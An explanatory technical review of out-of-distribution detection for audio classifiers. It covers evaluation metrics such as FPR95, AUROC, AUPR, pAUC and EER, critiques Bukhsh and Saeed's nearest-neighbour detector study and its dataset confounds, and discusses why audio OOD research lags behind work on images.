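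If OOD is positive, FPR95 can mean the share of ID clips that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD clips. To catch all four OOD clips, detector A needs a threshold just below 0.4, which flags one ID clip, or 25%. Detector B needs one just below 0.15, which flags three, or 75%. This swaps the two detectors' scores, reversing their ranking. The class a paper calls positive doesn't always show which class the 95% refers to. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD positive but still computes FPR95 with 95% of the ID data accepted. AUROC avoids the problem because swapping the classes and reversing the score doesn't change the pair count.

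Research on machine faults treats the anomaly as positive, so a false positive is a healthy machine that the detector flags. Papers on synthetic speech differ on which class is positive. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the fifth in a series of challenges on detecting fake speech, uses "false alarm" for a fake that the detector accepts, which is consistent with treating ID as positive. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) follows an ISO/IEC standard that treats fake speech as positive, so a false positive is a genuine recording classified as fake.

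### When unfamiliar sounds are rare

FPR95 and AUROC do not depend on how common OOD sounds are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 44%, about the average that Bukhsh and Saeed report for their vocal-sound classifier, and receives 10,000 clips, of which 1% are OOD. It flags 56 of the 100 OOD clips and 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution clips, or 495, so only about one in ten of its 551 alarms is correct.

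This share is the precision of the alarms. (Precision here treats a flagged OOD clip as the success.) If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1 - \text{FPR})}{\pi\,(1 - \text{FPR}) + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{TPR})}$$

On a test set that is half OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 92%. When unfamiliar sounds are rare, improving the FPR95 would not help much. With an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 100 unfamiliar clips but still raise 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in six would be right. The 95% rule causes most of the false alarms. An operator who accepts 99.9% of familiar clips instead would get about ten false alarms but would miss more unfamiliar sounds, and FPR95 does not measure how many more.

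A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off by plotting precision against recall, the share of OOD clips that the detector flags. The area under the curve, AUPR, is roughly the average of the precisions measured each time the detector catches another OOD clip as the threshold falls. For detector A these precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 80%. For detector B they are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 4/7, which average 89%. B scores higher because its alarms at the largest distances are all correct.

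McDermott and colleagues prove that AUPR is not generally better than AUROC when one class is rare, although many researchers recommend it in that case. If two adjacent clips in the ranking are in the wrong order, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises AUPR more if they are near the top. The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes do the most harm. AUPR suits an operator who has time to listen only to the twenty most distant clips each day. If missing an unfamiliar sound is much worse than a false alarm, the mistakes further down the list matter more, and AUPR gives them little weight.

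AUPR also depends on the proportion of OOD clips in the test set. Random guessing gets an AUPR of about 50% if half the clips are OOD and about 1% if one in a hundred is, so a value from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to performance where OOD sounds are rare. *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such measures, notes that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and one class is rare, which is when people most often recommend it. AUPR also has two versions, depending on whether OOD or in-distribution clips are the positive class. McDermott and colleagues found that AUPR can favour some groups over others. They simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall AUPR. This helped the first group far more than the second, and in one set-up it made the second group's AUROC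 worse.

### Partial AUROC

The best-known tests of machine-fault detection come from DCASE, a yearly series of challenges in sound analysis. They use AUROC, labelled AUC, and pAUC, a partial version covering only false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. Anomalies are the positive class here, so in this range the detector flags at most 10% of normal recordings. Factory staff would ignore a detector that raised more false alarms than that.

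*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for pAUC as a count of pairs, like the one for AUROC. The pAUC count includes only the tenth of normal clips with the highest anomaly scores, because these cause false alarms at a strict threshold. Each machine in the 2026 development data has 100 normal and 100 anomalous test clips, so the pAUC compares ten normal clips with 100 anomalous ones. If the limit were 25% instead of 10%, detectors A and B would each have one normal clip to compare. A ranks one of the four anomalous clips above it and B ranks three, so their partial scores would be 25% and 75%.

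Published pAUC values do not seem to be on this scale. Guessing would put about 5% of the pairs in the right order, because the normal clips in the count are the hardest to beat. Yet the two baseline systems of Nishida and colleagues, which are not strong, have pAUC values between 50% and 60% on every machine. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes the DCASE measure as a standardised pAUC, which would explain this. The usual standardisation stretches the scale so that guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector 100%. If $q$ is the share of correct pairs and $p$ the limit on the false-positive rate, then

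$$\text{pAUC}_{\text{std}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{q - p/2}{1 - p/2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.1$, a published pAUC of 60% means that only about 24% of the pairs were in the right order.

DCASE combines the AUC and pAUC values of all machines into one score. According to *ECHOv2* (2026), which introduces a model for machine sounds, the 2020 challenge used the arithmetic mean and later challenges used the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low values. For two values of 90% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 70% and the harmonic mean is 64%. A lower score in a later year may therefore reflect the change of mean as well as harder data.

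### Equal error rate

Research on fake audio mostly uses the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips the detector rejects equals the share of fake clips it accepts. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%. Detectors A and B both have an EER of 25%. A rejects one ID clip and accepts one OOD clip at a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, and B does the same between 0.3 and 0.4. Like AUROC, the EER does not depend on which class is positive. *ESDD 2026* (2025), a challenge on detecting fake environmental sounds, uses the EER as its measure.

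Equal error rates are rarely what a user wants. *ASVspoof 5* replaced the EER as its main measure with a detection cost, on the grounds that most speech in practice is genuine:

$$\text{DCF}(\tau) = C_{\text{miss}}\,(1 - \pi_{\text{spf}})\,P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) + C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi_{\text{spf}}\,P_{\text{fa}}(\tau)$$

Here $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine clips that the detector rejects and $P_{\text{fa}}$ the share of fakes that it accepts. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) gives the settings as 5% fake speech, a cost of 1 for rejecting a genuine clip and a cost of 10 for accepting a fake. The weights on $P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{fa}}$ are then 0.95 and 0.5, so a one-point rise in rejected genuine speech adds almost twice as much to the total cost as a one-point rise in accepted fakes. The challenge divides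 this cost by a constant and ranks systems by its minimum over all thresholds. The EER remains common. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, a study of fake-speech detection from November 2026, uses it as its main measure.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Computing an EER or a minimum cost requires labelled test data, because the labels determine the threshold. Somebody who installs a detector has to choose the threshold before knowing which inputs are unfamiliar. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a strong fake-speech detector, which had an EER of 0.21% on its home dataset, on recordings from outside the laboratory. The EER there was 11.2%, but when they kept the threshold from the home dataset, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. It still ranked most clips correctly, but the scores of most genuine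 speech fell below the old threshold.

Zhou and Wang also prove that adjusting the scores without changing their order cannot change the EER. The same holds for AUROC and FPR95. One such adjustment lowered the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4% without changing the EER. They recommend reporting this average alongside the EER, using a threshold set on other data. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing fake-speech detectors, instead uses accuracy at a single fixed threshold. Accuracy can be misleading when fakes are rare, since a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate if only 1% of the clips are fake.

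Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a similar gap with images. They tested ODIN on a classifier of small photographs, using pictures of house numbers as the OOD data. ODIN missed 50.9% of the house numbers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the ID images, but only 18.5% when the threshold was chosen on the test data to balance the two errors. Part of that improvement came from flagging more ID images, 18.5% instead of 5%. Finding the balanced threshold also required labelled house numbers.

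FPR95 is less misleading in this respect, because its threshold depends only on ID data. But researchers usually compute that threshold from the ID test clips, and the detector may accept fewer than 95% of new clips from another microphone or room. Choosing other settings on the OOD test data makes results look too good on every measure, including FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* therefore provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

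### Averages, small samples and single runs

An average over several OOD datasets depends on which datasets the researchers picked. Bukhsh and Saeed's keyword classifier has an average FPR95 of 17.0% with the k-NN detector, but the seven individual values range from 2.63% to 52.29%. Adding another easy dataset would lower the average without improving the detector. Such averages give each dataset the same weight, however many clips it has, whereas pooling all the clips into one test gives larger datasets more weight. Kwok and colleagues show this effect of pooling for the EER. In one example, the EER threshold was −3.78 with one subset of the data and 1.95 when another replaced it. With both subsets in the test, the threshold stayed close to the first value, at −3.67, and moved towards 1.95 only when they cut the first subset to a tenth or a hundredth of its size.

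Their remedy is to compute a separate EER for each speech synthesiser and publish the worst as well as the average. Across 164 synthesisers and nine kinds of genuine speech, three detectors had average EERs of 8% to 11%. For the hardest synthesiser, the EER averaged 64% to 87%, which is worse than guessing. The worst case matters more for security because an attacker can choose the synthesiser.

Small test sets add random error. A typical DCASE test compares 50 normal clips from one recording condition with 100 anomalous clips. The 5,000 resulting pairs all draw on the same 150 clips, and for an AUC of 70% a standard approximation gives a standard error of about four points. A gap of three points between two systems on one machine is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The pAUC has even more random error because it uses only ten normal clips. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan (2026), in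 *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings*, estimate this error with a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly draw test clips at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference between two systems on each draw. The range that holds the middle 95% of these differences shows how much the result depends on the particular clips. One of their changes raised the average score by 2.76 points, with an interval from 2.19 to 4.88, so the choice of clips is unlikely to explain the gain.

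A bootstrap over test clips does not measure the variation from training, which starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. When Nishida and colleagues trained one of their baselines five times, its AUC on one machine was 69.62%, with a standard deviation of 9.95 points. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares ten image networks that differ only in this randomness, and finds that the same detector's FPR varies widely between them and that the ranking of detectors sometimes changes. Networks trained on ImageNet were more consistent.

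*Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) measured how often comparing detectors over a few trials would mislead a researcher about which is best. Each detector was run 1,000 times per image dataset, each time with a new random split into known and unknown classes and a newly trained network. The researchers then drew five trials per detector, as a typical paper might run, and noted which detector had the best average. They repeated this draw 10,000 times. ODIN won most often, but two others also had a substantial chance of winning. On one dataset, with AUPR as the measure, every detector won more than 15% of the time, including plain maximum softmax probability.

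Many studies run fewer than five trials. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) criticises earlier work on text for relying on a single trained model, and uses several training seeds and checkpoints (saved stages of training) instead. Bukhsh and Saeed report one number for each audio test and don't show how much it varies across training runs, so small differences between their detectors could be due to chance.

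## How well did the method work in its first tests on audio?

Bukhsh and Saeed compared nearest-neighbour detection with three other detectors in four settings, and it had the lowest average FPR95 in all four. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from less than 0.1 to almost 18 percentage points. As far as they knew, nobody had built a benchmark for OOD detection across several kinds of audio before. They released the study in October 2022 and presented it in June 2023 at ICASSP, a large conference on speech and signal processing.

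### Two classifiers and eight datasets

The first tests used two MobileNet classifiers, both trained from scratch on 980-millisecond inputs. One was trained on the six vocal sounds in Vocalsound, and the other on 31 English keywords from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus (MSWC), a collection of one-second clips that each hold a single word. The vocal-sound classifier labelled 90.75% of its own test clips correctly, and the keyword classifier 90.05%.

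Each of these datasets served as OOD data for the other classifier. Six more served as OOD data for both:

- Voxforge, speech in six languages
- CREMA-D, actors speaking with six different emotions
- ESC-50, environmental sounds
- 20 Spanish keywords, also from MSWC
- Speech Commands, single words such as "stop" and "left"
- FluentSpeech, spoken requests to a device

Bukhsh and Saeed then repeated the test with EfficientNet-B0, another image network, whose embeddings have 1,280 numbers instead of MobileNet's 1,024. This table shows the average FPR95 over the seven OOD datasets, followed by the average AUROC, in percent:

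| ID data and network | k-NN | GradNorm | ODIN | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal sounds, MobileNet | 43.94 / 92.40 | 61.84 / 85.33 | 63.96 / 84.90 | 64.43 / 84.85 |
| Keywords, MobileNet | 17.00 / 95.88 | 26.84 / 93.29 | 20.03 / 94.62 | 45.11 / 91.64 |
| Vocal sounds, EfficientNet | 16.71 / 96.87 | 24.15 / 94.86 | 16.77 / 96.53 | 35.93 / 94.06 |
| Keywords, EfficientNet | 19.63 / 95.20 | 32.39 / 93.27 | 41.01 / 92.17 | 45.61 / 92.19 |

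The abstract's improvements of 17% in FPR95 and 7% in AUROC are percentage-point differences (17.90 and 7.07) from the runner-up, GradNorm, in the table's top row. The relative reduction in FPR95 was 29%. With the same network but keywords as the ID data, the method beat ODIN by only 3.03 points in FPR95 and 1.26 in AUROC. For EfficientNet on vocal sounds, the FPR95 was practically tied.

GradNorm came second in two settings and ODIN in the other two. ODIN nearly matched the k-NN detector for EfficientNet on vocal sounds, but it accepted twice as many OOD clips for EfficientNet on keywords. Nearest neighbours would have been the safest choice for someone who had to pick a detector without knowing how the others would perform on their network. The k-NN detector's consistency across the four settings is better evidence for the method than the 17 points.

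Changing the network sometimes mattered more than changing the detector. On vocal sounds, EfficientNet with plain MSP had a lower FPR95 (35.93%) than MobileNet with nearest neighbours (43.94%). On keywords, EfficientNet made every detector worse, though MSP only slightly. Bukhsh and Saeed do not give EfficientNet's accuracy or its results on the individual datasets, so the reason is unclear.

### Where the lead comes from

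The averages hide large differences between the OOD datasets. The next table gives the FPR95 of the MobileNet classifiers, with the best of MSP, ODIN and GradNorm for each dataset next to the k-NN detector. (Picking the best one each time flatters the alternatives, because a user wouldn't know in advance which to pick.)

| OOD dataset | Vocal sounds: best other | Vocal sounds: k-NN | Keywords: best other | Keywords: k-NN |
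|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other ID dataset | 82.44 | 53.70 | 2.87 | 4.65 |
| Voxforge | 31.45 | 39.43 | 2.40 | 2.73 |
| CREMA-D | 46.34 | 28.28 | 2.51 | 2.63 |
| ESC-50 | 53.75 | 49.00 | 5.50 | 9.75 |
| Spanish keywords | 81.58 | 46.20 | 56.21 | 39.37 |
| Speech Commands | 79.59 | 48.96 | 63.44 | 52.29 |
| FluentSpeech | 52.41 | 42.05 | 7.30 | 7.62 |

For the vocal-sound classifier, most of the gain comes from the three single-word datasets. On those, the k-NN detector averages 49.6% and GradNorm averages 82.6%, a gap of 33 points. The average gap on the other four datasets is under 7 points, and on one of them, Voxforge, both ODIN and GradNorm beat the k-NN detector by about 8 points. The overall gain would have been much smaller if the benchmark had included one single-word dataset instead of three.

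When keywords are the ID data, ODIN has a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC than the k-NN detector on five of the seven datasets, but most of these differences are tiny. The k-NN detector beats ODIN on average because it does much better on the two hard datasets, Spanish keywords and Speech Commands. These are the near-OOD cases, where a detector is most useful.

Even so, its absolute performance there is poor. The keyword classifier's detector accepts 52.29% of the Speech Commands clips. With MobileNet, the office cough counter would let through 49% of spoken commands such as "stop". That is still a clear improvement on MSP, which would let through 80%.

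### Comparison with older detectors

Bukhsh and Saeed also tried five classical anomaly detectors on the embeddings of the vocal-sound MobileNet. These results are again averages over the seven OOD datasets:

| Detector | What it measures | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the input from the other data | 97.21 | 52.09 |
| LODA | How rare the input is in histograms of random one-dimensional projections | 97.75 | 32.69 |
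| PCA | How far the input departs from the main directions of variation | 93.92 | 51.92 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around the input, compared with around its neighbours | 70.74 | 85.15 |
| One-class SVM | Which side of a boundary around the training data the input lies on, and how far from it | 61.24 | 76.70 |
| k-NN | Distance to the 100th neighbour | 43.94 | 92.40 |

Isolation forest, LODA and PCA did about as badly as guessing, or worse. LODA's AUROC of 32.69% means it usually rated unfamiliar sounds as more familiar than real vocal sounds. Reversing its score would have given 67.31%. Either the OOD embeddings fall where most of the training data lie in these projections, or the score has the wrong sign.

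Bukhsh and Saeed attribute the success of nearest neighbours to having the whole training set available for comparison. That can't be the full explanation, because the local outlier factor also compares an input with individual training embeddings, and its FPR95 was 27 points higher. Unlike the k-NN detector, it divides by the density around the neighbours, and it used 20 neighbours instead of 100. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The one-class SVM used an odd value of 0.25 for ν, the parameter that caps the share of training data left outside the boundary, so it could treat up to a quarter of the genuine vocal sounds as outliers while fitting. Bukhsh and Saeed do not mention tuning any of these detectors, so the table shows that nearest neighbours beat five particular configurations, but it is weaker evidence about the five methods in general.

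### Missing comparisons

The study cites the original papers on the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score but tests neither. The Mahalanobis distance is the more serious omission. MSP, ODIN and GradNorm do not score the embedding directly, so outperforming them may show only that embeddings contain useful information missing from the output. Testing whether individual neighbours add anything requires comparison with a method that uses the same embeddings and the class labels, such as distance to the class means, and none of the five classical detectors uses the labels.

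Bukhsh and Saeed also do not explain why they set $k$ to 100 for vocal sounds and 5 for keywords. *Distilled Non-Semantic Speech Embeddings with Binary Neural Networks for Low-Resource Devices* (Lee and Saeed, 2022) uses the published splits of the same two datasets, with 15,570 training clips for Vocalsound and 69,868 for the English keywords, or roughly 2,600 clips per vocal sound and 2,250 per keyword. The classes are similar in size, but one $k$ is 20 times the other. As a share of the reference set, 100 neighbours out of 15,570 is about 90 times as much as 5 out of 69,868. Neither class size nor the density formula explains such a large difference. If Bukhsh and Saeed chose $k$ by looking at the OOD test results, the k-NN figures are too optimistic. If they chose it some other way, the figures may be fair. They do not report ODIN's settings either.

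Some of these differences may be due to chance. Every ESC-50 figure is a multiple of 0.25%, which fits a test set of 400 clips, so on keywords ODIN's 5.50% and the k-NN detector's 9.75% are 22 and 39 clips. With 400 clips, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Most of the other test sets are much larger, and there the differences between training runs probably matter more. When Hofmann and colleagues trained their own detector five times on machine sounds, its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two detectors on the same network share some of this variation, so it partly cancels when they are compared. Still, a 3-point lead from a single run, like the one over ODIN on keywords, is weak evidence, while the 18-point lead on vocal sounds is much harder to explain by chance.

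### Does the detector recognise the sound or the dataset?

Each dataset has its own microphones, rooms, file formats and clip lengths. If all the familiar sounds come from one dataset and all the unfamiliar ones from others, a detector can score well by using these differences, without responding to what the recordings contain.

Clip length may explain some of these results. The k-NN detector for keywords has an FPR95 below 10% on five datasets, but 39% on Spanish keywords and 52% on Speech Commands. Bukhsh and Saeed attribute this to the similarity of the tasks, since those two datasets, like the detector's own, consist of single spoken words. But all three also consist of clips about one second long, while recordings in the other five are generally longer. A detector that only picked up whether a clip was a complete word or a second cut from a longer recording would produce much the same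 pattern. The vocal-sound classifier's results are similar. MSP accepts about 80% of the clips in each single-word dataset and between 40% and 58% in each of the others, even though one of those, ESC-50, isn't a speech dataset.

Bukhsh and Saeed do not describe how they turn a long recording into one vector, which determines how length would affect the embedding. Lee and Saeed trained their classifiers on a random second from each clip but tested them on entire clips. If Bukhsh and Saeed did the same, some embeddings summarise one second of audio and others summarise several.

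Two older studies show that such worries are realistic. *Word-level Embeddings for Cross-Task Transfer Learning in Speech Processing* (2019) used a collection of speech, music and noise in which every clip shorter than 1,024 milliseconds was noise, so a classifier could have identified those clips by length alone. The researchers removed the short clips and plotted the embeddings of the rest. The speech formed two separate clusters, one containing only recordings from the US government. Although the network had learned to represent speech by training on audiobooks, its embeddings still reflected where a recording came from.

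Mazumder, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus* (MSWC), measured the gap between their dataset and Speech Commands. They built MSWC from recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud on their own computers and phones, often with static, wind or mouse clicks in the background. Software estimated where each word began and ended and cut it out. In Speech Commands, people recorded each word by itself. Mazumder and colleagues trained small networks to recognise "left", "right", "down", "yes" and "off", and to label everything else as unknown or background. A network trained on Speech Commands classified 85.2% of that dataset's test clips correctly but only 60.4% of the clips from MSWC. Most of its errors were target words that it labelled "unknown".

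A change of dataset can therefore make a familiar word look unfamiliar. Removing the most unusual fifth of the MSWC clips raised the accuracy only to 62.3%, so badly cut words explain little of the drop. Background noise and pronunciation are more likely causes, since people say a word differently in the middle of a sentence. The gap was smaller in the other direction. A network trained on MSWC scored 85.3% on MSWC test clips and 78.6% on Speech Commands, perhaps because the noisier training data had prepared it for more varied conditions.

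MSWC has tens of thousands of English keywords, so a researcher could easily run a cleaner test by training on 31 of them and using others as the OOD data. Familiar and unfamiliar clips would then have the same length, kinds of microphone and audio compression. Bukhsh and Saeed report no such test. Their test on Spanish keywords comes closest, since these went through the same process as the English ones and differ mainly in language and speakers. The k-NN detector accepted 39.37% of the Spanish keywords, against 56.21% for ODIN. This is probably the fairest of the 14 MobileNet tests, and k-NN did clearly better than ODIN in it. The result also suggests that the detector's rates of 3% to 10% on other datasets may be a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar word spoken into the same microphone.

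### Mislabelled test clips

Some of the clips counted as OOD came from the same classes as the ID data. Coughing, sneezing and laughing are classes in both ESC-50 and Vocalsound. Bukhsh and Saeed define OOD data as having different labels from the ID data, but they list all 50 ESC-50 classes as OOD, and the multiples of 0.25% in their results suggest that they removed none of the 400 test clips. With eight clips per class, 24 of the 400 would belong to the shared classes. This overlap has only a small effect on the results. If the k-NN detector classified all 24 as ID, its FPR95 on the remaining clips would be 45.7% instead of 49.0%.

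Words shared by the English keywords and Speech Commands could matter far more. *Speech Commands* (2018) lists "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go" among that dataset's command words. Bukhsh and Saeed give the number of classes as 12, and the usual 12-class version has these ten words plus one class for other words and one for silence. MSWC leaves out English words with fewer than three letters, which excludes "no", "up", "on" and "go". The full corpus contains at least five of the other six, the ones Mazumder and colleagues used in their comparison.

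It is unconfirmed whether any of them are among the 31 keywords. MLCommons' *Multilingual Spoken Words Dataset*, the corpus's download page, offers a small "microset" of 51 English and Spanish words, which matches the total of the study's 31 and 20 classes. Neither the page nor Bukhsh and Saeed list the words, but anyone who downloads the microset can check.

If all six words are shared and the 12 classes have equal numbers of test clips, half of the "unfamiliar" clips are words that the classifier knows. A detector that worked as intended, accepting 95% of known words and rejecting everything else, would then have a poor FPR95 of 47.5%, not far from the reported 52.29%. The reported AUROC of 84.14% does not quite fit this worst case. It would be 75% if the detector could not tell the shared words from the ID clips at all and ranked everything else perfectly. Perhaps fewer words are shared,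 or the different recording conditions make the shared ones look somewhat less familiar.

The ID keywords also contain errors, because the software sometimes cuts a word in the wrong place. To find bad clips, Mazumder and colleagues used a method similar to nearest-neighbour distance. They took 50 random clips of a word, sorted their embeddings into five clusters, and measured how far each remaining clip was from the closest cluster centre. Then they listened to the 50 closest and the 50 farthest clips. Over 25 English words, an average of 3% of the closest clips were wrong, compared with about 20% of the farthest. For "shirt" the figures were 0% and 54%. For "did", which is short and hard to cut, both were 32%, so distance did not help separate bad clips from good ones.

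This is separate evidence that distance in an embedding space can pick out odd recordings. It also means some of the keyword clips that Bukhsh and Saeed count as ID are probably word fragments. The threshold has to accept 95% of the ID clips, so if more than a few percent of them are fragments, it has to be loose enough to let some fragments in. That lets in more OOD clips too, so cleaner test data might lower the FPR95.

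### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, though one would not take much work. Bukhsh and Saeed released their code, the trained MobileNets and the embeddings, so anyone could vary $k$ or add the Mahalanobis distance without training a network. Measuring the variation between training runs would still require training new networks.

The closest later experiment, published by Hofmann and colleagues in February 2026, used machine sounds. It tested nearest neighbours, MSP and the two detectors missing from the earlier study, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, over five training runs. The network, a small transformer, told the seven ID machines apart with 97.6% accuracy. All the recordings came from one dataset and lasted 10 to 12 seconds, so differences in length should matter much less than in the tests on speech. Hofmann and colleagues' own method had an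 FPR95 of 22.35%, which they present as an improvement on MSP's 36.43%. Nearest neighbours therefore apparently did no better than MSP, even though MSP had the highest average FPR95 in all four of Bukhsh and Saeed's settings.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Hofmann and colleagues used embeddings of 32 numbers instead of 1,024 or more, and much longer recordings, which are harder to represent with a single vector. But the ranking from 2022 did not hold for a different network and kind of sound. Nearest-neighbour distances are still used for audio. In September 2026, Wilkinghoff and Tan were still studying when these distances succeed at finding faulty machines, a task where there may be no classifier whose confidence could be used instead.

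## Why has audio been studied less than images and text?

Audio has fewer shared tests for OOD detection than images, and probably fewer studies, but the gap is smaller than it looks because much of the work on unfamiliar sounds goes by other names. When Bukhsh and Saeed called OOD detection "severely understudied" in audio in 2022, other researchers had already spent years studying how to detect unknown acoustic scenes, fake voices and faulty machines. Audio researchers lacked, and still seem to lack, a common way to compare general-purpose detectors such as k-NN, MSP and energy.

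### Shared tests

Someone with a new OOD detector for images can compare it with dozens of others without running them. *OpenOOD v1.5* provides four standard benchmarks, results for nearly 40 methods and a public leaderboard. One of its near-OOD sets for ImageNet contains 5,879 images that a research team selected by hand. Its benchmark on small photographs leaves out 1,203 images from one OOD collection because they overlap with the ID data. New methods such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* still use these tests. Other researchers audit them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) looks for a particular construction error in OOD benchmarks for images, text and documents, and finds it in a document benchmark but not in the standard image pairings.

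Audio seems to have no comparable benchmark in general use. Bukhsh and Saeed chose their own eight datasets. Among later studies, Hofmann and colleagues used machine sounds, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* used ESC-50. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used Kinetics-Sound, a collection of sounds from videos of human actions. No two of these studies use the same ID classes, so their error rates can't be compared.

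A lack of data does not explain why audio has been studied less. *Multi-label Open-set Audio Classification* (Sridhar and Cartwright, 2023) released a large set of artificial soundscapes with ten ready-made divisions into known and unknown classes. None of the three later studies used it, perhaps because its clips can contain several sounds at once.

Text has been studied more than audio but less than images. Hofmann and colleagues, whose method is mainly meant for text, call OOD detection for natural language "still underexplored". Most existing methods come from work on images, and many need a classifier, but a language model that summarises or translates has no fixed list of classes. Even so, Hofmann and colleagues could base their summarisation test on earlier work by Ren and colleagues, leaving out one retracted dataset, whereas for audio they made their own split. It may be fairer to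 say that images are unusually well studied than that audio is uniquely neglected.

### Earlier work under other names

Bukhsh and Saeed's claim to be first covers only work "across a variety of datasets", and Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested speech in 2016. Their MSP detector separated clean English speech from noisy speech with an AUROC of at least 98% for each of eight kinds of noise, and from Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85%. On a second network, whose error rate barely rose when they added noise (from 29.69% to 30.43%), MSP's average AUROC was only 80%. An extra module trained on artificially distorted speech raised it to 97%. They also suggested that future work could check whether an input lies unusually far from other examples of its predicted class, which is close to what a nearest-neighbour detector does.

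A closer precedent is open-set acoustic scene classification, which uses open-set recognition to identify the kind of place a recording comes from, such as a park or an airport. The DCASE challenge included such a task in 2019. Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues compared three detectors on its data in *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020). The best, an autoencoder adapted from computer vision, reached an AUROC of 85.5%. Another was a threshold on the softmax output, which is the same method as MSP, though they don't use that name. They call it the most popular technique for classifying scenes, so there must have been a fair amount of similar work by 2020.

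Several other audio tasks overlap with OOD detection:

| Task | Question | Main difference from OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | Is this a keyword or some other word? | Training usually includes examples of other words |
| Speaker verification | Is this the person who enrolled? | The comparison is with one voice, not the whole training set |
| Spoofing detection | Is this speech genuine or fake? | Training usually includes both kinds |
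| Anomalous sound detection | Does this machine sound normal? | There may be no classes to recognise |
| Recording-location identification | Which known place is this, if any? | The place matters, not the sound |

Speech Commands includes a class for other words, which can teach a network to reject the kinds of words in that class but may not teach it to reject other sounds, such as a sneeze.

Some of this work uses nearly the same method as a nearest-neighbour detector. *EnvId* (2024), a forensic tool, identifies where a recording was made by comparing its embedding with a prototype for each candidate place. If the distance to every prototype exceeds a threshold, it rejects the recording as coming from somewhere else. Kather, Ghani and Stowell (2025), in *Clustering and novel class recognition*, applied nearest neighbours to animal-sound embeddings from 15 models. They used the neighbours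 to classify sounds rather than reject them, because they wanted to judge how well each model's embeddings group the sounds by class.

The fields are not completely isolated. *Neural Codec Source Tracing* (2025), which is about identifying the system behind a synthetic voice, cites the original papers on MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and deep nearest neighbours. But the fields' different vocabularies make it easy for researchers to claim to be first. Sridhar and Cartwright believed in 2023 that nobody had applied open-set methods to recordings with several simultaneous sounds. In *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection*, Pham, Le and Le (2026) present their system as the first attempt to bring open-world learning to audio. It marks unknown sounds in a recording, a person labels them, and the model then learns them as new classes. Each claim may be true under its own narrow definition,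 but a reader who saw only the claims would miss the earlier work on the subject.

Inconsistent vocabulary can't fully explain the gap, because research on images had the same problem. *OpenOOD* drew its 35 methods from anomaly detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and work on model uncertainty, and *OpenOOD v1.5* lists confusing terminology among the field's three main pitfalls. But unlike the audio methods, the image methods were still compared on the same tests.

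Some areas of audio research have shared tests. Machine fault detection has a yearly challenge, and *AUDDT* covers 31 datasets of fake audio. However, the "out-of-domain" results in *AUDDT* measure how well a fake-audio detector works on new data, not whether it can flag the data as new. Few tests measure whether an ordinary sound classifier, such as one for keywords or coughs, can recognise an input it was never meant to handle.

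### Images first, audio in the appendix

The explanation with the most evidence is that researchers develop detectors for images and try them on sound later, if at all. Xu and Yang's study is a good example. They start from the last layer of a classifier, where each weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies a feature $h_i(x)$ and adds the result to the score of class $j$. A few large contributions often dominate the score, so an unfamiliar input that happens to trigger them can look like a confident match. Xu and Yang therefore cap every contribution during training and use:

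$$\bar{c}_{ij}(x) = \min\left(W_{ij}\,h_i(x),\ \lambda\right)$$

The limit $\lambda$ follows a running average of the largest contributions in the training data. The detector then computes the energy score from the capped contributions. Nothing in this procedure is specific to images, so it could just as naturally have been developed on sound.

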